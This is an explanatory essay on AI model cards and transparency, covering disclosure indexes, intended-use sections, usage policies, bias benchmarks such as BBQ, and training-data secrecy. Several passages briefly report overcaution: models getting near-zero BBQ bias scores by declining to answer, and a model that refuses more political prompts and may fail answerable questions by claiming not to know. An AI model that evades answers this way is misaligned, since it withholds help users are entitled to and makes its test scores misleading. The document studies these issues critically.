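The four other documents date from 2025, so they may differ from what those companies publish now. Google, xAI and Meta still called theirs model cards. All five documents cover severe risks in some form, but Google and Meta also reported on environmental impact, which has no section in Anthropic's card. Developers can evidently add severe risks without dropping the older subjects. The dashes in the last row leave open whether the other four companies tested for bias, because a one-sentence description may omit a short section.

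### Scoring 50 models with the AI Transparency Atlas

Mamirov and colleagues also tried to score documentation automatically. They listed items a developer should disclose and gave them weights that added up to 100. For each item, a program searched the public web for information about the model. Three language models independently labelled what it found as "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and a majority vote determined the final label. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

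The developers xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Across all the models, the largest losses were 148 points for deception, 124 for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 116 for child safety. Each of these items was worth four points per model, so if the totals cover all 50 models, they lost about three-quarters of the 200 points available for deception.

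The weights strongly affect these results. Safety evaluation and critical risks account for 45 of the 100 points, while fairness and bias together account for three and energy use for one. A developer could publish nothing on fairness, bias or energy use and still score 96%. The weights also affect the list of largest losses, because energy use could lose at most 50 points even if no developer had disclosed it. The scores therefore cannot show whether reporting on danger has displaced reporting on social impact.

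Some items also do not apply to every model. Even for a fully documented smile detector, there would be nothing to report on hallucinations, deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Those items are worth 14 points, and none of the three labels means "not applicable". The 50 models included vision systems, so part of the gap between providers may reflect the kinds of models they build.

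The accuracy of the labels is harder to judge. Mamirov and colleagues did not report checking them against human scorers. A majority vote can correct a random error by one language model, but not an error that all three share. If the search misses a paragraph in a 200-page document, the scorers may also mark a disclosed item as absent. They must judge quality to tell "detailed" from "mentioned", and Bhat and colleagues' human raters had often disagreed about quality. Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The text refers to 23 subsections, but the table lists 36, and the range for lower-scoring providers differs between the abstract, a figure caption and the conclusion.

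In a separate part of the study, Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and found that more than 90% included evaluation metrics. Liang and colleagues found that in 2022, fewer than half of the cards for even the most downloaded models had an evaluation section. Practice may have improved, but Mamirov and colleagues did not explain how they chose their 100 cards, and they counted even brief mentions. Their finding that section names vary widely is more convincing because it doesn't require judging quality. They counted 947 different names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

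The Atlas is reasonable as a quick first search for missing subjects. A difference of a few points between two developers means little, and a score of 80% does not mean that outsiders could check 80% of the results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined what checking would require, using about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing, such as a setting used to generate the answers. Where both a developer and an outside party reported on the same test, the outsiders provided 16.6% of these details and the developers none.

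The missing details matter because published scores often conflict. When more than one organisation had reported a result for the same measure, the scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. But only one organisation had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so most scores could not be compared. To repeat a test of a language model, outsiders need the exact prompt and settings as well as the public test sets that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for.

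## Intended use and out-of-scope use

The Intended Use section comes second in the 2019 template, and Mitchell and colleagues expected it to frame the statistics in the rest of the card. Readers need to know a model's intended use to judge whether its error rates are acceptable. The smile detector was meant for cartoon effects, photo albums and descriptions for blind people, and "particularly" for younger audiences. Its worst result, the high false discovery rate for older men, hardly matters in an app that draws cartoon smiles on teenagers' selfies, but it matters more in a program that describes family photographs to a blind person.

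### The wording of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 cards

OpenAI's card for GPT-2 has the same kinds of entries, but they are forecasts. In passages that appear in Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium*, OpenAI wrote that it "primarily" imagined researchers using the model, and it described the secondary uses, including chatbots, as "likely". The smile detector's developers had trained it to detect smiles, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word and was guessing how people would use it.

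The exclusions were more useful. Customers can easily apply the exclusion of uses "that require the generated text to be true", since a legal search tool needs true text and a fantasy game doesn't. The advice to study biases before putting the model into systems that interact with people was harder to reconcile with the rest of the card, which listed chatbots among the likely uses. For bias, OpenAI reported a comparison of two sizes of the model, which showed no statistically significant difference. That supports treating both sizes with the same caution, but it doesn't show how biased either would be in a particular product.

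The GPT-3 card excludes uses that "cause societal harms", a phrase Xu and Mustafaraj found vague. The phrase defines the excluded uses by their results, so a company planning a hiring tool can't tell whether the tool is out of scope without first testing whether it would harm people.

OpenAI's *InstructGPT Model Card* (2022) describes a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. It explains that OpenAI made access subject to its usage guidelines and terms of use because of the model's limitations and "the breadth and open-ended nature of its capabilities". So by January 2022, readers had to consult those two documents to find out what the model was not for.

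### Why a general-purpose model has no single intended use

A developer who has one use in mind for a model can choose which groups and errors to test based on that use, but this doesn't work for a model with many uses. One customer might use it to summarise court rulings and another to write short stories. An invented event is a serious error in a summary but expected in a story, so no single error rate describes the model for both customers. The two uses also affect different people, so a tester would need to compare different groups. OpenAI's post on GPT-3 apps described more than 300 applications and a community of tens of thousands of developers, many without a traditional background in AI or software engineering. The company could not have tested the model for each of their products, and most of the products did not exist when it finished training.

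*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, describes one speaker's view that the model's large "capability surface" makes it hard to determine the full range of uses or ensure that they are safe. Since GPT-3 accepts any text, nobody can anticipate everything it might do. OpenAI had already written in its *GPT-2 Model Card* that it was difficult to know what testing procedures could be applied.

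Benchmarks give a buyer only partial evidence of how well a model would work in a planned product. Patients using a medical chatbot, for example, ask vaguer questions than those on a medical exam and leave out details. Even a very long list of benchmarks would cover only some uses, and the buyer would still have to judge how closely any benchmark resembled the product.

The breadth of general-purpose models also changes what an exclusion means. In the 2019 template, an out-of-scope use was one the model had not been built or tested for. Nearly every particular use of a general-purpose model fits that description, so a developer can't exclude them all and still sell the model. It instead excludes the uses it objects to, including some that the model would do well. In InstructGPT's card, OpenAI wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation compared with GPT-3 was that it usually followed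 instructions even when this could lead to harm. If a model writes convincing scam emails, a warning that it performs poorly won't deter scammers, so the developer needs a rule against that use and a way to enforce it.

Out-of-scope sections now list both uses for which a model is unsuitable and uses that are prohibited. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found 87 instances of out-of-scope uses in the model cards it examined. Some were listed because the model was not designed for the situation, and others because the stakes were too high. The card for Falcon-180B, a large open language model, excludes "production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation", which leaves the user to decide what is adequate. A newer template, in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), has the writer state whether a model is general-purpose and include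 potential misuse among its out-of-scope uses. This is sensible, but readers then need to know whether an entry means that the model will fail at a task or that the use is prohibited.

### Policies, licences and filters

Most of the rules moved into usage policies, which developers can revise without issuing a new card. According to Xu and Mustafaraj, OpenAI changed its policy seven times between the GPT-3 period and the early months of GPT-4, mostly to add requirements for particular cases and reorganise the text. In January 2024, it condensed the disallowed uses into four universal rules. The changelog reproduced by Practice Source shows that "a universal set" of policies (OpenAI, 2025) has covered all its products since October 2025.

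Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has universal standards, extra requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for certain products such as chatbots and services for minors. The high-risk category began when Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* announced additional safety measures for products that affect healthcare decisions or give legal guidance. This category is the closest successor to the old out-of-scope list because it covers legitimate uses in which a mistake could badly hurt someone.

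A company that lets people download its model cannot close their accounts, so it may put the rules in the licence instead. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require users to follow an acceptable-use policy. A licence is stronger than a warning because the developer can take legal action over a breach, but only after discovering it. OpenAI had the same difficulty with GPT-2, which anyone could download. It watched public forums for signs of malicious use, a method that would miss anyone who did not post about it.

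Developers that keep the model on their own servers can build some of the rules into the product. In 2021, OpenAI offered customers a free content filter to help ensure that applications were "used for their intended purpose". OpenAI also banned adult content for the time being, because its system could not reliably separate harmful from acceptable material. Its token quotas and rate limits restricted how much text a customer could generate and how quickly.

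The cards themselves now contain little about intended and out-of-scope uses. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has a short section that refers readers to the usage policy. Cards for open models often still have a full section on uses, but it may not narrow down what the model is for. One such card, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), lists "text generation" as a direct use of a language model and adds that its use cases "are not exhaustive".

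### The case of a hiring tool

Critics of this change can argue that buyers can no longer tell which tests apply to a given task. Developers can reply that a policy they enforce does more than a warning customers can ignore. Both arguments are easier to judge with a specific product, such as a program that uses a general-purpose model to rank job applications for a recruiter.

If a developer had built a model to screen job applicants and followed the 2019 template, the card would list the kinds of jobs and applicants the model was for. It would also report how often the model rejected suitable people, with separate results for groups such as older women. The nearest evidence in the Fable 5.1 card is probably the BBQ test for stereotypes. A poor BBQ score would be a reason for concern, but a good one would not show how many qualified applicants a screening product turns away, because BBQ consists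 of short questions about imagined situations.

The policies contain rules for hiring but no results. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in 13 areas, including employment. By June 2026, OpenAI had replaced "decisions" with "actions", which also covers transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. An AI agent that sends rejection letters by itself would clearly break this rule, but a tool that makes recommendations to a recruiter would not if the recruiter reviews them.

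Human review of a hiring tool's shortlist can catch unqualified applicants the tool selected, but not qualified applicants it rejected. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and the tool shortlists 100 people, 80 of them qualified. A recruiter who reads the shortlist carefully can remove the 20 unqualified people. But nobody reads the 900 rejected applications, which include 70 qualified applicants, nearly half of the total. If most of those 70 are over 50, the recruiter will not notice that either. Someone has to check a sample of the rejected applications and compare the tool's results across groups, a kind of test that the template assigned to the developer.

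Anthropic classes employment as a high-risk use and requires human oversight and disclosure that AI is involved. In August 2025, its *Usage Policy Update* clarified that these requirements apply only when consumers see the model's output, not to dealings between businesses. On the most natural reading, they cover a chatbot that advises job seekers but not a tool that ranks those job seekers for a recruiter, though the ranking tool has more influence over who gets the job. Anthropic's universal standards still apply to both. A later version of the policy may close this gap. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* describes a version effective from 12 November 2026 that requires review by a qualified person, disclosure and independent safety controls for AI recommendations in 12 areas, including employment. If that version also drops the exception for businesses, the recruiter's tool will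 need all three.

Enforcement is also difficult. Anthropic has a team that monitors use of its products, and OpenAI can suspend accounts. Either company could detect that a customer was sending it job applications. But it couldn't tell from the request whether a recruiter studies the model's answer or rejects the lowest-ranked applicants without reading their applications, because that happens on the customer's side. OpenAI was better placed to ask about this when it reviewed each customer's app before launch, a requirement it dropped in October 2022.

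A recruiter who pastes applications into a personal ChatGPT account faces a stricter rule. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using output about a person to make employment decisions about them, even if a human reviews it. The terms also make users responsible for checking that the output is accurate and suitable for their purpose. In the GPT-2 card, OpenAI recommended that deployers study bias themselves. By 2026, it had made a similar recommendation a condition of use, but it still did not provide the test results that would help people meet it.

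### Medical advice

Developers can handle medical advice more easily because the use is visible in the conversation. A model can recognise a question about a drug dose and decline to answer or suggest a doctor. System cards also offer more evidence about this use. The Fable 5.1 card includes health results and a section on users in mental distress, which the maker of a medical chatbot can use as a starting point.

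A usage policy rule does not necessarily change what the product does. In October 2025, OpenAI prohibited using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, "such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, as Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* explains. Viral posts claimed that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions, but OpenAI executives responded that the model's behaviour had not changed, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*. The clause therefore restricted users more than it restricted the model. OpenAI had reason not to block medical questions, since general health information is useful to many people and the line between general and tailored advice is hard to draw.

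Such clauses also serve the company's own interests. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers about legal advice as one way in which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic protect themselves from claims, by shifting liability to users. *Do No Harm?* (2026), a paper on medical chatbots deployed on the web, similarly summarises OpenAI's position that its models are not specifically designed or approved to give medical guidance, and that developers who use them in healthcare must ensure compliance with medical regulations. The statement about design and approval would have fitted well in the out-of-scope section of a model card as proposed in 2019, where readers could have compared it with the model's test results.

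The reply about enforcement is therefore convincing for recognisably harmful requests, such as help with a scam, and for models that stay on the developer's servers. It is much weaker for ordinary products in sensitive fields, where the buyer mainly needs to know how often the model will be wrong, and for whom. Developers could keep their policies and still supply some of this information by publishing results for a few common uses, such as screening job applications, which would help the many customers who share those uses.

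The companies that build products on these models could also write the missing statement, since they know what their product is for. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) proposes "prompt cards" with an Intended Use section based on the 2019 template. Its example is an educational program that turns football statistics into written descriptions of players. Professional scouting and questions unrelated to the data are out of scope. This statement is as narrow as the smile detector's, even though a general-purpose model writes the descriptions. The maker of a hiring tool could be equally specific and test the tool on real applications. But the results would hold only for the model version tested, and companies such as OpenAI and Google release new versions every few months.

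## Results for different groups of people

To compare a hiring tool's mistakes across age groups, a tester needs to know how old each applicant is and whether the tool was right about them. Buolamwini and Gebru had the equivalent information for every portrait in Gender Shades. A chatbot's developer usually has neither. Most users don't mention their age or race, and a request for a bedtime story has no correct answer. The person harmed may also be someone who never uses the chatbot but whom it writes about.

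Some of the newer tests check whether a chatbot serves certain users worse than others. Most of them check what a model writes or draws about groups of people, and developers can run these without knowing anything about their users. A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of a good result on the other. For example, a chatbot could write about Nigerians without stereotypes and still misunderstand questions in Nigerian English.

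*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that fairness depends on context, so nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a system that works in many contexts. It instead proposes specifying the steps that providers and deployers should each take.

### Word associations in GPT-3

In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues measured which words the model connected with gender, race and religion. For gender, they gave it unfinished sentences such as "The detective was a" and compared how likely the next word was to be female, such as "woman", or male. Male words were more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations they tried, including banker and sheriff. Female words were more likely for occupations such as nurse and receptionist.

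"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, took the logarithm of the probability of a female word divided by that of a male word, and averaged it over all the occupations. Zero would mean balance, and a negative number means that male words are more likely. The average was −1.11 for plain sentences such as "The detective was a", −2.14 for sentences such as "The competent detective was a", and −1.15 with "incompetent". If these are natural logarithms, male words were typically about three times as likely as female ones in the plain sentences, and more than eight times as likely after "competent".

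For race, the researchers had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "The Black man was very" 800 times each, then scored the words it used with a list that rates words as positive or negative. Across seven sizes of the model, "Asian" had the highest score in three and "Black" the lowest in five. For religion, they counted which words appeared near mentions of each faith, and found "violent" and "terrorism" more often near Islam than near other religions.

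Brown and colleagues warned that a passage about slavery contains many negative words without being hostile to Black people, so a score based on a word list can reflect a text's subject rather than its attitude. The probes also do not show whether these associations would affect an answer to a real request, such as help with a job reference.

### The people in DALL·E 2's pictures

An image generator's associations between jobs and groups of people are visible in its pictures. OpenAI's 2022 document on DALL·E 2 used sample pictures to show that the prompt "lawyer" tended to produce older, white-looking men and "flight attendant" tended to produce women. OpenAI published its measurements elsewhere.

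To make the model safer, OpenAI filtered sexual and violent images out of its training data. In a post about the filtering, OpenAI reported that the word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the remaining captions, while "man" became only 6% less frequent. OpenAI corrected most of this imbalance by giving more weight in training to the kinds of images the filter had made less common.

In July 2022, OpenAI changed how the product handled prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". It announced that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The announcement gave only this ratio, which could describe a rise from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%.

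Even a full set of percentages would have been hard to judge. The ideal error rate for a smile detector is zero for every group, but a developer could aim for pictures of firefighters to match the actual workforce, the whole population or an equal split between men and women. The same pictures would look more or less biased depending on the target.

### How BBQ works

BBQ, the main bias test in Anthropic's cards, is closer to the older kind of evaluation because every question has a correct answer. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed it to test when stereotypes change a model's answers, since a difference in word probabilities may never affect the output.

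In one example, two men arrive at a lawyer's office, one carrying a stack of papers and the other using a wheelchair. The model must say who was unable to understand the discussion, choosing either man or an answer such as "cannot be determined". This question is ambiguous, and "cannot be determined" is correct because the text doesn't say. A disambiguated version adds that the man in the wheelchair laid out his legal case while the other man struggled with the technical terms. The correct answer is then the man with the papers, which contradicts the stereotype.

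Each version also comes with the opposite question, in this case who understood the discussion well. Asking both questions distinguishes a model that relies on the stereotype, which will change its answer, from one that tends to pick the man in the wheelchair regardless of the question. The benchmark also varies the order in which the two people appear.

Parrish and colleagues wrote 325 question templates, each based on a stereotype with a documented source, and filled them with different groups to produce 58,492 questions. The questions cover nine categories: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socio-economic status. Individual crowd workers answered 95.7% of a sample of the questions correctly.

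The researchers report a bias score as well as accuracy, because two models can make equally many mistakes but differ in how often those mistakes follow a stereotype. For ambiguous questions, the score is:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers ÷ all answers that pick a person − 1)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 ambiguous questions right by answering that it cannot tell. In the other 20 it picks a person, and 15 of those choices follow the stereotype. The score is 0.2 × (2 × 15/20 − 1) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%. A score of 100% would mean that every answer followed the stereotype, and −100% that every answer went against it.

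The formula simplifies to the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of anti-stereotyped ones, divided by the total number of questions, which here is (15 − 5)/100, or 10%. A much less accurate model, with 40 wrong answers, 25 stereotyped and 15 anti-stereotyped, would also score 10%, so the score should be read alongside accuracy.

For disambiguated questions, Parrish and colleagues use only the part of the formula in the second brackets. They don't multiply it by the share of wrong answers, because a stereotyped answer to these questions can be correct.

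"BBQ: A Hand-Built Bias Benchmark for Question Answering" (2021) found that models did poorly when the text lacked an answer. None got more than 67.5% of these ambiguous questions right, and 56% to 77% of their errors followed the stereotype, depending on the model. When the text did contain the answer, overall accuracy was up to 3.4 percentage points higher if that answer agreed with the stereotype, and for most models the gap exceeded 5 points on questions about gender. In one template about two students' rooms, UnifiedQA picked the obese student as the sloppy one 80.1% of the time and never picked the other student, though that result rests on just 72 examples.

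### Whether a low BBQ score means much

A model can get a bias score of 0 on BBQ by not answering the questions. Anthropic found this with some of its own models, as it described in a 2023 post, *Challenges in Evaluating AI Systems*. The company was pleased with the scores until one of BBQ's developers, who by then worked there, asked whether the models were answering at all. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), whose subtitle refers to "vacuous neutrality" in small language models, reports BBQ's bias scores together with F1, a measure of how well a model does the task. Developers can give readers a similar check by publishing accuracy on the disambiguated questions, which a model that never picks a definite answer will get wrong.

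BBQ can hardly distinguish between very accurate models, because the bias score on ambiguous questions cannot be larger than the share of wrong answers. A model with 99% accuracy scores at most 1%, even if every mistake reflects a stereotype. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so a model may have learned some of them in training, and its score would then overstate how well it handles unfamiliar questions.

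Biases can also cancel out in an average. If a model follows one stereotype and reverses another equally often, its overall score is zero. Even a strong overall bias can vary by topic. UnifiedQA showed a strong overall bias against people described as Black or African American, but the bias was much stronger in questions about crime than in questions about anger and violence.

The most serious doubt is whether multiple-choice answers predict behaviour in ordinary use. *Bias in Language Models: Beyond Trick Tests and Toward RUTEd Evaluation* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared standard short-answer measures of gender-occupation bias with bias in the bedtime stories, user personas and English lessons that models wrote, and found no significant correlation. BBQ's short questions have the same weakness, although the paper did not test them.

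Parrish and colleagues anticipated much of this, writing that a low score does not prove a model is unbiased, that each category has only about 25 templates, and that the stereotypes come from English-speaking American culture. Other researchers have addressed the last limit by writing versions for other countries, such as KoBBQ for South Korea. BBQ can still be defended because a bad score is informative even if a good one isn't. A model that calls the obese student sloppy without evidence has a real fault, and BBQ can find it with little effort. BBQ is therefore useful for catching regressions during development, but less useful as the main evidence of fairness in a published card.

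### Changing the user's name

OpenAI's test with names comes closer to measuring how a chatbot treats its users. ChatGPT may know a user's name because the user has mentioned it or entered it in the settings. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, compared the answers to the same requests when only the user's name changed. The names were associated with men and women and with four racial or ethnic groups, and the requests covered 66 tasks.

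In one example, a request for five simple projects for "ECE" led an older model to suggest early childhood education projects to "Jessica" and electrical and computer engineering projects to "William". Either answer would be reasonable on its own, so the stereotype is visible only when the two are compared.

A language model did most of the comparing, partly so that people would not have to read private conversations. Its judgements matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time for gender, but less often for race and ethnicity. OpenAI found no difference in overall quality between groups. Differences that reflected a harmful stereotype appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas for older models. The rates were highest for stories and other open-ended writing.

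A rate of 0.1% would mean about a thousand such answers in every million comparable conversations. The test was limited to English, treated gender as binary, and relied on names, which are only one signal of who someone is. Parrish and colleagues, who used names in some BBQ questions, called them "a highly imperfect proxy". A user's dialect or a remark about a disability could affect answers in ways a name does not.

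*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a more flexible search that also uses open-ended questions. The program changes the group mentioned in a question, scores the answers for bias, and writes new questions in the areas where it found the most bias, such as parental care when the groups are men and women. Some versions replace the explicit label with a first name or another stereotyped trait. Unlike a fixed set of questions, this method allows problems to be explored further, but its results are harder to compare between models because the questions change.

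### Bias results in recent cards

The bias figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic documented in April 2026, appear in *Section 8*, a third party's notes on the card. The notes also include some results for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

| Measure | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ accuracy, ambiguous questions | 100% | – |
| BBQ bias score, ambiguous questions | 0.01% | – |
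| BBQ accuracy, disambiguated questions | 84.6% | 90.9% |
| Political even-handedness | 94.5% | 97.4% |
| Answers that include opposing political views | 47.0% | 43.9% |
| Refusals on political prompts | 13.5% | 4.0% |

The bias score of 0.01% adds almost no information to the accuracy of 100%, because a model that makes almost no mistakes must have a bias score near zero. If Anthropic used all of BBQ, the model gave about three more stereotyped answers than anti-stereotyped ones across 29,246 ambiguous questions.

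Mythos Preview failed about 15% of the disambiguated questions, whose answers were in the text, compared with 9% for Opus 4.6. If it failed because it had become too cautious and claimed not to know, users would get worse help with texts that mention disability, race or religion. OpenAI's GPT-5 card, from August 2025, shows a similar pattern. The reasoning version of GPT-5 got about 95% of ambiguous questions right but only about 85% of the disambiguated ones, a lower score than its predecessor o3 got.

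The summaries of newer Anthropic cards are less specific. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5's results on usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity together as "broadly comparable" to Opus 5's. It describes the same group of results for Mythos 5.1 as mixed compared with Mythos 5's. Readers have to look up the BBQ results to learn whether stereotyping got better or worse. Mowshowitz noticed some slippage in the corresponding chapter of the Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 card but thought most of the rates were still very high.

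The chapters on model safety and health in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report separate results only for users under 18. OpenAI tested six topics, including eating disorders and emotional reliance, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all of them. These tests check whether the model applies stricter rules to teenagers. They don't compare the accuracy of its answers for teenagers and adults, as an evaluation in the style of the 2019 proposal would.

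OpenAI reports one average score for each version of HealthBench and does not break it down by patients' sex, age or ethnicity. On HealthBench Professional, which tests how well a model helps clinicians, Astra scored 64.7, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A clinician could not tell from these averages whether the model's advice is worse for women. HealthBench scores each open-ended answer against a list of criteria, so OpenAI could compare the average scores for questions about female and male patients.

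### Political bias

The word "bias" now often refers to politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls political even-handedness "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias in Claude". In its test, a model receives paired requests from opposing sides of an issue, and a language model judges whether both answers show similar depth and engagement.

On Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%), while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66% (Fortune, 2025). The small differences should be treated with caution because Anthropic designed the test and ran it on its competitors. OpenAI uses its own 500-prompt evaluation, based on its rules for how ChatGPT should behave, and Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports a 30% reduction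 in bias.

Fortune links this interest to the Trump administration's procurement rules and to the business risk of public complaints about bias. Political tests are also useful in their own right, because a chatbot that argues well for only one party could mislead many voters. But a model can treat the parties equally and still give worse answers to people who write in a particular dialect, so political scores cannot replace results for different groups of people.

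### Which group results remain

The table lists the kinds of group results that the 2019 template invited, sorted by what has happened to each since. It covers Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card and the model safety and health chapters of OpenAI's Astra card.

| Kind of result | What remains |
|---|---|
| Language | Reported, in two pages of multilingual tests for Fable 5.1 |
| Dialect or accent | No section |
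| Disability | Covered only through BBQ, for people mentioned in a question |
| Combined groups | Covered only through BBQ, for people mentioned in a question |
| Users' gender, race or ethnicity | No section |
| Users' age | Under-18 safety tests for Astra, without a comparison of accuracy |

Language has probably survived as a grouping because it is easy to test. Testers can translate a benchmark without knowing anything about the users. Accents can also be tested. For its 2024 GPT-4o card, OpenAI tested the model on a varied set of human voices and found that it performed slightly, but not significantly, worse than on a standard voice.

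In BBQ, 1,556 questions, less than 3% of the total, concern disability, according to the breakdown in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024). A model could therefore become much worse on these questions while its overall score stayed almost unchanged.

Questions about combined groups, which pair race with either gender or socio-economic status, make up 27,120 questions, or 46% of the benchmark. To test a stereotype about Black women, for example, Parrish and colleagues compared a Black woman with a Black man, a white woman and a white man. A model with an intersectional bias should pick the Black woman in all three comparisons. The results were too inconsistent to show that any model did this, possibly because the two people in a question often shared a characteristic. Parrish and colleagues therefore analysed these questions separately,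 a distinction that is lost when a developer combines all the questions into one BBQ score.

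## Training data and model details

When a chatbot misunderstands one dialect more often than another, its training data is a likely cause. The 2019 template covered training data and methods but allowed companies to withhold proprietary details. In the early years of large language models, developers often published much of this information anyway.

### What developers disclosed from 2019 to 2022

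OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links in Reddit posts that had a score of at least three, which gave it about 8 million documents. It kept the text private but published a list of the 1,000 most common web domains, with a count for each. Readers could use the list to look for a particular site or see what kinds of sites Reddit users had favoured. OpenAI also described the model's architecture and said it had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

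Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and described its mixture of training data. The mixture included Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and WebText2, an expanded version of GPT-2's training data.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training text | Average passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
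| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

The mixture matters because a list of sources doesn't show how much each one influenced the model. Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the available text but 3% of what GPT-3 was trained on, because OpenAI repeated the sources it considered better. OpenAI did not explain what was in Books1 and Books2, which together supplied about a sixth of the training text.

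The Gopher, PaLM and OPT papers each included a datasheet for the training data as well as a model card. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, also published a datasheet for the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. Google reported that half of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens came from social media conversations, which is useful to know for anyone planning to use the model for formal writing.

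### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, describes a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) trained to predict the next token, using public data and data licensed from others. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware and computing power, the training method and how it built the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

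Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that same month that competition was a more salient reason for secrecy than safety, though he expected safety to become more important. He said that he considered training data a technology and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters.

Short descriptions of training data became normal. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that the 2025 model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 described training data very briefly, in much the same way as the cards for earlier versions.

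### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an attempt to measure such changes across companies. It began with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), and researchers from Stanford and other universities have since produced two more editions. They give each company one point for each of 100 items it discloses. The items cover the resources used to build the model (upstream), the model itself and its release (model), and its use (downstream). In the 2025 edition, 20 of the 34 upstream items are about data, such as the five largest sources of licensed data and the pay of data workers. Another nine are about computing, including the energy used.

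| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | Public documents found by the researchers | Reports from the companies | Reports from seven companies, and the researchers' own search for six |
| Items | Original 100 | Original 100 | Revised 100 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The researchers changed their method each time, so the rise and fall in average scores don't necessarily mean that companies became more open and then less so. In 2024, they let companies earn points for facts that had not been public before. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items each, which accounts for much of the rise. All three areas improved by 6 to 7 points each, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024).

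The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), replaced many items with more specific ones and added four companies, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14 each. The published scores of the nine companies also assessed in 2024 average about 49, so the added companies account for roughly half of the fall in the average score. Mistral, which dropped 37 points, sent a report in 2024 but not in 2025. The revised items might partly explain why Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, but neither the added companies nor a missing report can explain those losses.

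The index is more convincing about which subjects companies avoid. In 2023, companies earned an average of 20% of the points for data and 17% for computing. Two years later, with different items and several different companies, Wan and colleagues still found training data and computing among the most opaque subjects. Even AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, no longer disclosed how much computing it used to train its model, as it had in 2024. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Brown and colleagues had at least tried to do this for GPT-3, and had admitted that a bug left some overlap in place.

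### Why developers became more secretive

Competition is the best-supported explanation for why companies withhold details of model size, computing and methods. OpenAI gave it as a reason, and Sutskever ranked it first. Copyright cannot explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's number of parameters, because that number does not reveal whose work the model was trained on. Competition does not always lead to secrecy, though. The three highest scorers in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may reward openness. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

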